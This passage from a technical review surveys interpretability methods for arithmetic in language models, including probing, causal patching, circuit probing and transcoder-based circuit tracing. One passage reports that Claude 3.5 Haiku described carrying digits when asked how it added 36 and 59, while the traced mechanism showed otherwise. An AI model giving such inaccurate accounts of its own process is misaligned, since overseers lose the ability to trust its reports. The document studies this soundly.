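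But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles back into the original model, its accuracy barely changed, reaching 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Training on the circles had evidently changed other things that affect accuracy. A cleaner version of the circles isn't enough to correct the original model's mistakes, though the model may still use them.

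### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the total. For the fixed vector d that each neuron adds to the stream, they measured what share of its length lies within the DAS subspace for the total,

‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖,

and selected the neurons that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. For plain sums this gave 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block. The neurons they selected in the same way for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except for one hours neuron.

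The table shows the model's accuracy after different ablations. The third column gives its accuracy with all the other neurons in that MLP block set to zero and the rest of the network intact. For tasks other than plain sums, the offsets cover one full cycle, such as 1 to 12 months.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in the block | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
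| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

Removing these 28 neurons does far more damage than removing the roughly 14,000 others, so the damage can't be a general effect of ablating part of the block. This evidence also doesn't depend on swapping activations within a trained subspace. DAS identified the neurons to test, but ablating them would have had little effect if the model didn't use them.

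The model still gets about a quarter of plain sums right without the 28 neurons, so they are not the whole mechanism. With only these neurons left in the block, most of the additional errors occur when both operands are large, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group is active at regular intervals as the total increases, and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions within each group of period 2, 5, 10 or 20 add up to an arrow pointing towards 22. Two of the neurons distinguish odd from even totals. Setting only these two to zero shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours, a small error that losing a short period would be expected to cause.

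The neurons also suggest how the model combines the operands. In Llama's MLP blocks, each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream:

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h),

where g and u are fixed weights and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting time with one set of weights and mainly the offset with the other. Multiplying the two readings could supply the products that rotation requires, the step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. In plain sums, however, all 28 neurons read both operands with both sets of weights, so it is less clear how the multiplication works there.

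### A carry that could be read but not controlled

Dalton tried in November 2026 to steer carries in two training stages of Olmo-3, with much less success. The carry probes had done clearly better than guessing at the end of the prompt. To reverse a carry, Dalton moved the activation along the probe's direction u (of length 1) to the average position μ of sums with the opposite carry:

h′ = h + (μ − u·h)u.

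The test used 73 sums that both versions of the model got right. In each, reversing the chosen carry should change exactly one digit of the answer and leave the next carry unchanged. As a control, Dalton also moved the activation the same distance along three random directions perpendicular to u, because any sufficiently large edit might disturb the answer.

The outcome was the log probability of the answer with the reversed carry minus that of the original answer. Steering along the carry direction changed this outcome by 0.004 more than steering along the random directions did in one version of the model, and by 0.002 less in the other. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Even an effect of 0.012, the top of the wider interval, would raise the odds of the reversed-carry answer over the original by only about 1.2%.

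This shows that a direction can carry readable information without being enough to control the answer. But the test was less favourable to steering than Feucht and colleagues' experiment. Dalton moved activations only as far as the average for the opposite carry, while Feucht and colleagues went to ten times the normal distance. One of the several places where Dalton steered was two-thirds of the way through the model's written working, where the probes were only 57% and 61% accurate. That is little or no better than always guessing the more common value, so there was little reason to expect those probes' directions to control the answer.

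Dalton then tried a version of DAS that also learns how large the subspace should be. The learned subspaces took up about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, but swapping them gave the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 new pairs. Copying whole activations at the eight tokens before a column's calculation never gave the complete predicted answer. A badly chosen direction can't explain this failure, because a whole activation includes every direction.

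The model may have also gotten the carry from its written working, by attending to an earlier statement such as "write 2, carry 1". When Dalton blocked attention to both the statement that produced a carry and the one that used it, the model from the final training stage got the relevant digit wrong more often than it did with random pairs blocked. Blocking only the statement that used the carry had little more effect than blocking a random one. In an exploratory test on 15 other pairs, patching whole activations also made the predicted digit somewhat more likely, but had little effect on the complete answer. So the carry may well influence the model, even though none of these edits could control it.

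The network may also have no separate carry to control. Rotation gives the right units digit without one, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failed carries caused GPT-J's errors. When its answer was 10 too low, the units digits were no more likely than usual to require a carry. Olmo-3 may work differently, but a readable carry could be a by-product of other features there too.

A probe's direction can also combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating features used only by the probe reversed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers, while ablating features used by both the probe and the model reversed up to 27%. If we steered along such a probe's direction, much of the edit would change features that have little effect on the model's answers.

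A failed steering attempt shows only that a particular edit, at a particular place and strength, didn't work. It would be more informative alongside a positive control, in which the same procedure changes another quantity in the same model, such as the units digit of the total. If steering could change that digit but not the carry, a weak method would be a less likely explanation for the failure.

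## Small transformers on which probing and causal tests were both run

Dalton tried and failed to steer a carry, but no second edit in the same model showed that the method could work there. Darade and Thorat included such a control in an experiment published in May 2026. In small transformers trained to find one digit of a number in another base, a probe could read a quotient almost perfectly at one token. They then replaced what the output positions take from that token. Replacements from a prompt with a different number or base never changed the answer, although the quotient depends on both. As the control, they used replacements from a prompt asking for a different digit, and these changed the answer as predicted nearly every time.

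### Digits in another base

The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to output the digit of N at that position in base B:

y = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 255 = 15×16 + 15, so with N=255 and B=16 the answer is 15 for D=0 and also for D=1. For D=2 it is 00, because there is no third digit. The formula suggests an algorithm in stages. With D=1, the network would compute B^D = 16, divide to get 15.94, round down to 15, and take the remainder modulo 16, which is 15.

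Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on number-base pairs not seen in training. In the prompts used for the tests, D's digit is the last token before the marker where the answer begins. The network can't combine all three inputs at any earlier token, so if it computes the quotient before it starts to answer, it must do so at D's digit.

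The probes found what the staged algorithm predicts. Layers count from 0.

| Quantity | Best place to read it | R² | R² from the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's digit, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D, before or after rounding | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Probes could already recover much of this from the untrained network. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score, compared with 98% for B^D. The test was also fairly easy, because the examples covered only ten bases and Darade and Thorat shuffled them before splitting them. A probe had therefore usually been trained on examples with the same base and digit position as those in the test.

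### What the output takes from D's token

The next step was to block attention from the output positions to D's digit, at some layers and not others.

| Layers with attention to D's digit blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 1–9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

The output evidently depends on this token early in the computation. Attention at layer 1 reads the residual stream as it stood after layer 0, whereas the quotient is easiest to decode after layer 2. But the quotient can already be decoded quite well before that, so the timing alone doesn't show what information from the token the output depends on.

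An attention head computes a key vector and a value vector from each token's stream. The key determines how much weight the token gets, and the head passes on the value. Darade and Thorat patched the keys and values of D's digit with those from a donor prompt at every layer, but only for attention from the output positions.

The prompt with N=255, B=16 and D=1 has the answer 15. If the donor has N=100, the quotient at D's digit is 6.25, so an output that relied on it would change to 6. If the donor has B=10, the quotient is 25.5. The output positions could still get the base 16 from the original prompt, in which case the output would be 25 mod 16 = 9, which is neither prompt's answer. It therefore matters that the experiment counted both how often the original answer survived and how often the donor's answer appeared.

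| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The last row is the positive control, showing that the patch can change the answer. Patching layer 1 alone transferred D in 68% of cases on average (43–81% across the three networks), so the output also picks up D at other layers. A five-layer network gave the same pattern.

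These results are compatible with the probe results. The quotient is present at D's digit, but the output does not read it from there. The probe reads the whole residual stream at that token, whereas the output positions receive only keys and values, which are linear functions of the stream and can leave out most of its directions.

Darade and Thorat suggest why a network might represent a quotient it doesn't pass on. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that combine N, B and D at the output will also run at D's digit, where all three inputs are available.

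The experiment therefore refutes only the version of the staged algorithm in which the network computes the quotient at D's digit and sends it to the output. The network might still divide at the output positions, since they receive all three inputs, but nobody has yet worked out what those positions do.

The patching results are also consistent with a different algorithm, in which the network works out every digit of N in base B at B's tokens, then uses D only to select one. Darade and Thorat's circuit search is evidence against this. They worked backwards from the output, blocking one attention connection at a time and keeping those that accuracy depended on. With only the kept connections, which were 20.25% of the candidates (counting each layer separately), the networks still got 93.40% of answers right. N, B and D reached the output by mostly separate routes, and the search kept no connection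 from N's digits to B's tokens. Of the 18 connections kept in any of the three networks, 17 were kept in all three.

This circuit is sufficient for most answers, but a different set of connections might also be. The search covered only attention and left the MLP blocks intact. The networks had trained on all six orders of N, B and D, but the interventions used only one. If D came first, the quotient could form at a token for N or B, a route these patches did not test.

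### An earlier contest between methods

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, had already compared several methods on one-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Their own method, circuit probing, looks for the weights that compute a hypothesised variable. They freeze the network and learn a mask that switches the neurons of one attention or MLP block on or off. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

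−(1/b) Σᵢ [Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)] + λ Σₙ mₙ.

Here b is the number of examples in a batch, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the block's outputs on examples i and j. The sum over j includes only examples where the variable has the same value as in example i, and the sum over k includes all examples. The loss is therefore low when equal values give similar outputs and different values don't. The last term counts the neurons left on, so it penalises large circuits.

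The circuit is then tested in two ways. In the first, a classifier stores one output vector for each value and gives each new output the value of the nearest stored vector. This shows how well the circuit separates the values. In the second, the circuit is removed to see whether the network depends on it.

The contest included linear and nonlinear probes and three causal methods. The first, Boundless DAS, is a form of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. The second, amnesic probing, erases all linearly readable information about a variable. The third uses counterfactual embeddings, which are activations edited until a probe gives a different reading.

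One network computed a² − b² modulo 113. Since this equals (a+b)(a−b), the network could either square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. Circuit probing and both kinds of probe recovered a² and −b² with at least 99% accuracy, and a+b and a−b with at most 1% accuracy. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear classifier can read a² from a copy of a by learning each number's square, whereas a+b depends on both numbers and is much harder to read from copies of them.

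The causal evidence is better. Boundless DAS swapped a² and −b² successfully 98–99% of the time, but the two alternatives only 1% of the time. Further training on a² alone was also faster than training a new network, while further training on a+b was slower. Removing the circuit for either square reduced accuracy from 100% to below 1%, but this is a less demanding test because each circuit contained more than half of the block's weights. Counterfactual embeddings changed the probes' readings but almost never produced the predicted answer.

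The methods disagreed about a network that computed a² + b modulo 113. It needs a² but has no use for b².

| Method | a² | b² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and nonlinear probes | 100%, from early in training | 100% |
| Circuit probing, accuracy of the classifier | Rises gradually to over 90% | 54.9% |
| Boundless DAS | Increasingly effective during training | Never effective |
| Amnesic probing | Erasing it lowers accuracy | Erasing it lowers accuracy |
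| Circuit probing, removal of the circuit | Destroys accuracy | Destroys accuracy |

The 54.9% accuracy is close to chance. Every nonzero square modulo 113 is the square of two numbers (for example, 4 and 109 both give 16), and the classifier was given an output for only one of them. It can get half the cases right by identifying the number, without squaring it.

Amnesic probing fails here because b² can be read from b, so erasing b² also erases most of what identifies b, which the network does need. Removing the supposed b² circuit was just as misleading. Lepori and colleagues reply that the classifier had already shown that this circuit doesn't compute b², so the effect of removing it is hard to predict. That is reasonable, but it means that ablating a circuit supports a claim about a variable only if the circuit has first passed the classifier test for that variable.

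Another network was trained on two tasks that share the variable *a* mod 29. One task also needs *b* mod 31, and the other needs *c* mod 23. Nonlinear probes could decode the variable that the current task didn't need, but linear probes and circuit probing could not. Removing the circuit for the shared variable left about 4% accuracy on both tasks. Removing the circuit for *b* left 3.2% on its own task and 28.1% on the other, and removing the circuit for *c* left 4.8% on its own task and 48% on the other, so the circuits are partly separate. Amnesic probing didn't show this separation, because it reduced accuracy to below 5% in every case.

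Circuit probing agreed with boundless DAS throughout, and it requires the researcher to propose only one variable instead of a complete algorithm. However, it can remove a variable but can't set it to a new value, so it can't test whether the answer changes to a particular predicted number. Lepori and colleagues also warn that failing to find a circuit doesn't prove the network lacks one.

### What later work has added

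Erasing information has continued to do badly in comparisons. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measured how completely an edit changes its target property and how little it affects other properties. Every method tested showed a tradeoff between the two, but edits that changed a property's value were more reliable than edits that removed the property. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also scores hypothesised variables by swapping their values.

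Boundless DAS, the reference method in Lepori and colleagues' comparison, also warrants some caution. Sutter and colleagues backed up their proof about nonlinear maps with experiments in which such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. Boundless DAS uses linear maps, so this result doesn't overturn its findings on the arithmetic networks.

Other tasks have produced the same mismatch between what a probe can read and what an edit can change. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points. However,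 intervening on the vectors that determine where attention goes showed that the nesting directions do help to choose the partner, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the removal test that they were unused.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network that solves Sudoku by repeatedly updating its internal state. Probes detected broken Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy, but removing a probe's direction did no more damage than removing a random one. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) used circuit probing to find a circuit that separated the values of the probed variable with 95% accuracy, yet removing that circuit reduced the network's margin over guessing by only about 8%.

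*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* shows that a carry in multiplication can be both read from a network's activations and patched to change its output. The carry into the thousands column appears as an angle on a ring, at the space just before the thousands digit. Patching this position from a product with a different carry produced the digit expected with that carry in 46% of cases after block 2 and 84% after block 4. In the ten-thousands column, the same patch worked only 15% of the time after block 4. At blocks 2 and 3, that carry was instead at the space before the neighbouring digit, where patches worked in up to 39% of cases. A researcher who had patched only the expected position might have concluded that the network hardly used the carry.

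Even where patching succeeded, the position might hold either the carry or the column's total including the carry. The paired products had the same column sum before the carry, so both explanations predict the same digit.

### Reading the two results together

Results are hardest to interpret when a patch changes the output at a place where the probe fails. Huang and Chang's counting network shows one possible reason. Patching a shape's middle-layer activations from an image with three shapes into an image with one raised the predicted count to 2, but never to 3. The patch seems to have moved something that contributes to the count rather than the count itself.

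If the researcher trained the patched direction, it may also work through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described. One check is to patch the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects. The misleading direction they found in GPT-2 had a large effect, but patching the block's entire output did not. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction they went on to validate also had a larger effect than the whole activation, so a larger effect is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that a direction is misleading.

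In the table, "effective" means that changing the quantity produces the answer the hypothesis predicts, and not just any change.

| Result | Example | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable and effective | The carry into the thousands column | The network uses this quantity, or one that varies with it, at this place | Pairs of prompts for which the rival quantities predict different answers |
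| Decodable but not effective | The quotient at D's digit | The tested route does not carry the quantity to the answer | A positive control on the same route, then other positions and routes |
| Not decodable but effective | Shapes in the middle layers of the counting network | The answer depends on something at this place | Probes for ingredients of the quantity and for nonlinear forms; if the direction was a trained one, a patch of the whole activation |
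| Neither | a+b in the network for a² − b² | No evidence for the quantity at this place | Whether both methods detect a quantity known to be there, and whether a backup hides the effect |

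## Tracing a sum through learned features

Darade and Thorat had to think of a quotient before they could test whether their network used one. Probes and targeted swaps require the researcher to name a quantity in advance, but when a network adds, it may use quantities that nobody has thought of. In circuit tracing, the researcher first learns a set of features from the network's activations, then works out what they mean.

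### Training a transcoder

A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed using transcoders to find circuits. The encoder computes feature activations z from the block's input h, and the decoder turns them into a prediction m̂ of the block's output m:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

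Each feature has a row in W_enc, which determines what activates it, and a column d in W_dec, which is the vector it writes to the residual stream. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing an open-source library for the method, reports that there are often at least 32 times as many features as entries in h. For a model the size of GPT-J, that would be at least 131,072 features per layer.

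Ameisen and colleagues use a function f called JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

‖m̂ − m‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ),

summed over layers. The first term penalises errors in the prediction and the second penalises active features, so the transcoder learns to predict the block's output with as few features as it can.

These equations describe a per-layer transcoder, which predicts one block's output from the same block's input. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features also read the stream at a single layer, but each has a separate decoder vector for that layer's block and for every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up what all the features so far write to it:

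m̂(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) z(k), for all layers k up to ℓ.

This makes graphs shorter, because models often repeat or amplify the same information over several layers. When a model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph reduced them to features in layer 1.

However, a shorter path may leave out steps that the network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a small Boolean network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature already writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, writing another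 of length 1 to a later layer raises the combined length only to √2, or about 1.41. A separate feature for the later step would usually increase the penalty more. If a network computed a carry in one layer and used it in the next, a cross-layer graph could therefore show a single step from the digits to the answer.

Training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 (an AI processor) for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and had to store about 4 terabytes of activations even after compression. Per-layer transcoders take less compute. In a 2025 review of the method, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders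 are generally better, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through the MLP neurons themselves, without a transcoder.

### Building the graph for one prompt

The researcher then replaces the MLP blocks with the transcoder. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the resulting model can behave quite differently from the original. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

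To get around this, the researcher makes two changes that apply to one prompt only. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real block's output and the transcoder's prediction. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting local replacement model behaves identically to the original, but only on the given input. The two models may still use different mechanisms, because the corrections would produce the right output even with a poor transcoder.

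With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of an edge from source s to target t, for per-layer transcoders, as

A = a × (dᵀ J e),

where a is the source's activation, d is its decoder vector, e is the target's encoder vector, and J describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention carry a vector from one place to the other. For a cross-layer transcoder, the researcher adds up this product over every layer that the source writes to before the target.

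Here is an invented example with a residual stream of only three entries, leaving out normalisation. A feature at the token "59" responds to numbers ending in 9. Its activation is 3 and it writes d = (1, 0, 0.5). An attention head at "=" gives "59" a weight of 0.5 and copies the vector unchanged, so (0.5, 0, 0.25) arrives for each unit of activation. A feature at "=" reads the stream with e = (1.2, −0.4, 0.8). The edge is

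3 × (0.5×1.2 + 0×(−0.4) + 0.25×0.8) = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

Suppose the target also receives 1.9 from a feature for numbers ending in 6 and −0.3 from the error at an earlier layer, bringing its total input to 4.0. If its threshold is 3.5, the target is active, but removing either digit feature would make it inactive, since the total would fall to 1.6 or 2.1. The target therefore detects a 6 together with a 9. We can't infer this from the edges alone, because they don't include the threshold.

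The full graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely answers. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the researcher can't trace anything back through them.

### Pruning, labelling and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues convert each edge into its share of the total absolute input to its target. In the invented example, the edge of 2.4 has a share of 2.4/(2.4+1.9+0.3), or 52%. If the target in turn has a 30% share of the answer's input, this path has an influence of 0.52 × 0.30 = 0.16. With all the shares in a matrix S, the influence over paths of every length is

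B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes, often still hundreds, and roughly a five-hundredth of the edges.

People then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. They also group features that play the same role on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. The diagrams in their papers therefore depend partly on human judgement.

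Finally, the researcher tests the graph on the original model. They usually reverse the sign of every feature in a group and see how other features and the answer change. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, they apply the change over a chosen range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, and let the MLP outputs in later layers respond. They keep attention fixed throughout.

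Some of these tests are almost certain to pass. In the invented example, reversing the source changes its contribution from 2.4 to −2.4 whatever the original network does, because the intervention uses the same weights that define the edge. Effects further along the graph and on the model's answer are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the answer as the most important evidence, and they chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

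The choice of intervention also favours positive results. Ameisen and colleagues often try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They set features to negative values because setting them to zero often doesn't change the answer. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared its effects on other features with its influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which supports the graphs well over the few layers that each removal covered. The graphs' predictions were much worse many layers after an intervention.

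### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered 95. To label the features active at "=", they used plots of each feature's activity across all 10,000 sums. Each plot has one operand on each axis, so sums with the same total lie on a diagonal.

| Kind of feature | Examples from the graph | Pattern on the plot |
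|---|---|---|
| One operand | "Add something ending in 9", "add something near 57" | Horizontal or vertical stripes |
| Lookup table | "A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9", "near 36 plus near 60" | Regularly spaced points, or a single patch |
| Sum | "The total ends in 5", "the total is near 92" | Diagonal lines, or a diagonal band |

The features form two main routes. In one, features for the last digits 6 and 9 activate a lookup-table feature for that pair, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. In the other, features for the approximate size of each operand activate a lookup-table feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which activates a feature for totals near 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of intermediate precision.

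The two results together determine the answer. For example, if "near 92" covers 88 to 97, 95 is the only total in that range that ends in 5. The model combines the two results first in features for totals ending in 95, and then in the answer itself. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last layers.

To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed groups of features in the original model.

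| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| First operand ends in 6 | Suppresses the last-digit route and leaves the size route mostly intact; the model answers 98 |
| Second operand ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either operand | Suppresses the size route and leaves the last-digit route alone |
| Lookup table for 6 and 9 | Spreads the probability over a range of about 5 |
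| Total ends in 95 | Spreads it over a wider range |

The answer 98 matches adding 9 to itself in the units column. By the same logic, removing the 9 should have given 92, because 6+6=12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The interventions support the claim that the routes are largely separate more strongly than the claim that each feature does exactly what its label implies.

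When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This did not match their trace of the 95 in the same conversation, which showed the same kinds of features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process.

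The answers alone don't rule out a carry. Both 6+9 and 9+9 carry a 1, so column addition would also give 98 if the model mistook the 6 for a 9. The internal evidence is stronger, because suppressing the last-digit route left the feature for totals near 92 mostly active. A sharper test would replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for a pair that doesn't carry, such as 1 and 2. The answer should then be 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3, if the routes are separate, or 83 if the model carries.

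A graph of one sum also can't show whether the model adds other numbers in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by calculating the connections between features that don't depend on the prompt:

V = (sum of the source's decoder vectors before the target's layer) · e.

These weights are hard to interpret across all features because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most connections made sense. For example, features for totals ending in 5 received input from lookup features for 6+9 and 7+8. This supports a more general mechanism, although V leaves out everything that attention carries between tokens.

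### Addition in tables, citations and longer expressions

Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in texts that contain no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by about $9,000 per row, from $26,880 to $35,820.

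Five features seen in plain sums also appeared in the journal citation whose year was changed from 1995 to 1998. Two other groups of features represented when the journal was founded. Suppressing the lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but a strong indirect effect through the sum features. This is useful evidence because the intervention method doesn't guarantee such an indirect effect.

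Sometimes a sum is only an intermediate step. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly answered 27. In the graph, features for 4+5 promoted the answer 9, but they also activated features that used the 9 in the multiplication. Other features that responded to the type of expression favoured this second use. The graph doesn't fully explain how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition, which has to happen before these features can help.

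### Advantages and costs

Circuit tracing can find quantities that the researcher didn't expect, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", which few people would think to train a probe for. It also shows how one feature affects the next, whereas patching measures the effect of changing one place. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath therefore recommend circuit tracing for generating hypotheses, which researchers can then test with probes and interventions.

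Circuit tracing is limited mainly by what it holds fixed or leaves out. In 2026, Draye and colleagues still listed fixed attention as a limitation of their library, although Kamath and colleagues had shown how to trace attention. Graphs omit inactive features by default, so a researcher can't see which feature would have favoured a different answer if the model hadn't suppressed it.

Error nodes can hide the rest of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware using words with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

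Labels are also less reliable outside arithmetic, where researchers can't plot a feature's response to every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a label such as "say 'during'" would have been too broad for any of the features involved.

The most serious problem for comparing methods is that the transcoder affects which kind of algorithm the graph seems to show. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review points out that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Suppose a model places the ten possible last digits around a circle. A transcoder can represent each digit with a separate feature, and the graph will look like a lookup table even if the model adds by rotation.

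This may be why graphs of sums show lookup features where Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible and treat their features as coarse and fine versions of the same method. But some of their features, such as those for totals beginning with 9, don't fit a description in terms of periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied other models, so the two methods may also have found real differences between the models.

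### Predicting wrong steps from their graphs

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (first released in October 2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used graphs to detect mistakes. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems in writing, replaced its MLP blocks with per-layer transcoders, and built a graph for each step. They summarised each graph as numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

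The table gives the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Synthetic arithmetic | School word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Best method without graphs | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| Graph classifier trained on the other task | 55.1 | 57.0 |

The graphs contain information about arithmetic errors, but what the classifier learned on one task helped little on the other. The classifier also isn't ready for practical use, because it had to flag 37% of correct arithmetic steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones, and building the graphs takes a lot of computation.

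Probing may still be able to detect these errors, despite the probes' poor score. Zhao and colleagues' probes read the average activation over a whole step and had to predict directly whether the step was wrong. Sun and colleagues' detectors, which compared decoded digits, did much better on a different model. The graphs' advantage may also depend less on their shape than one might expect. The arithmetic score fell only to 90.9 without the numbers describing how the graph is connected, but to 88.3 without those describing the features' activation and influence.

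In one case, Zhao and colleagues used a graph to correct a model's mistake. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model calculated 5+9=14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the step's graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and then reached the correct answer, 147. This shows that the feature influenced which operation the model wrote next. But a last-layer feature is close to the output, so suppressing it doesn't explain why the model multiplied too early.

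### Tracing towards a probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues traced attribution graphs that end at a linear probe's score instead of an output token. The score is θ·h, where θ is the probe's direction and h is the residual stream, so they could calculate edges to it as they would for a feature. Such a graph shows which features made a concept readable to the probe, even if the model never expresses that concept in its answer.

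They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe and another for the next token, then removed features that appeared in only one of them. For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the predicted token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8.

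The drop in the probe's score is unsurprising, since the graph selects features that contribute to it. The unchanged predicted token is more informative, because it means much of what the probe reads had no effect on the next word. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the token in 25% of cases, and in Llama-3.2-1B it hardly affected the score.

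The same technique could help show whether a probe that reads a total is adding the operands itself, although none of these concepts is arithmetic. If a graph traced from the probe led straight back to separate features for 36 and 59, the probe would probably be doing the addition. If it led to features for totals near 92 or ending in 5, the network would have done at least part of the addition.

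## Checking traced features against neurons found by intervention

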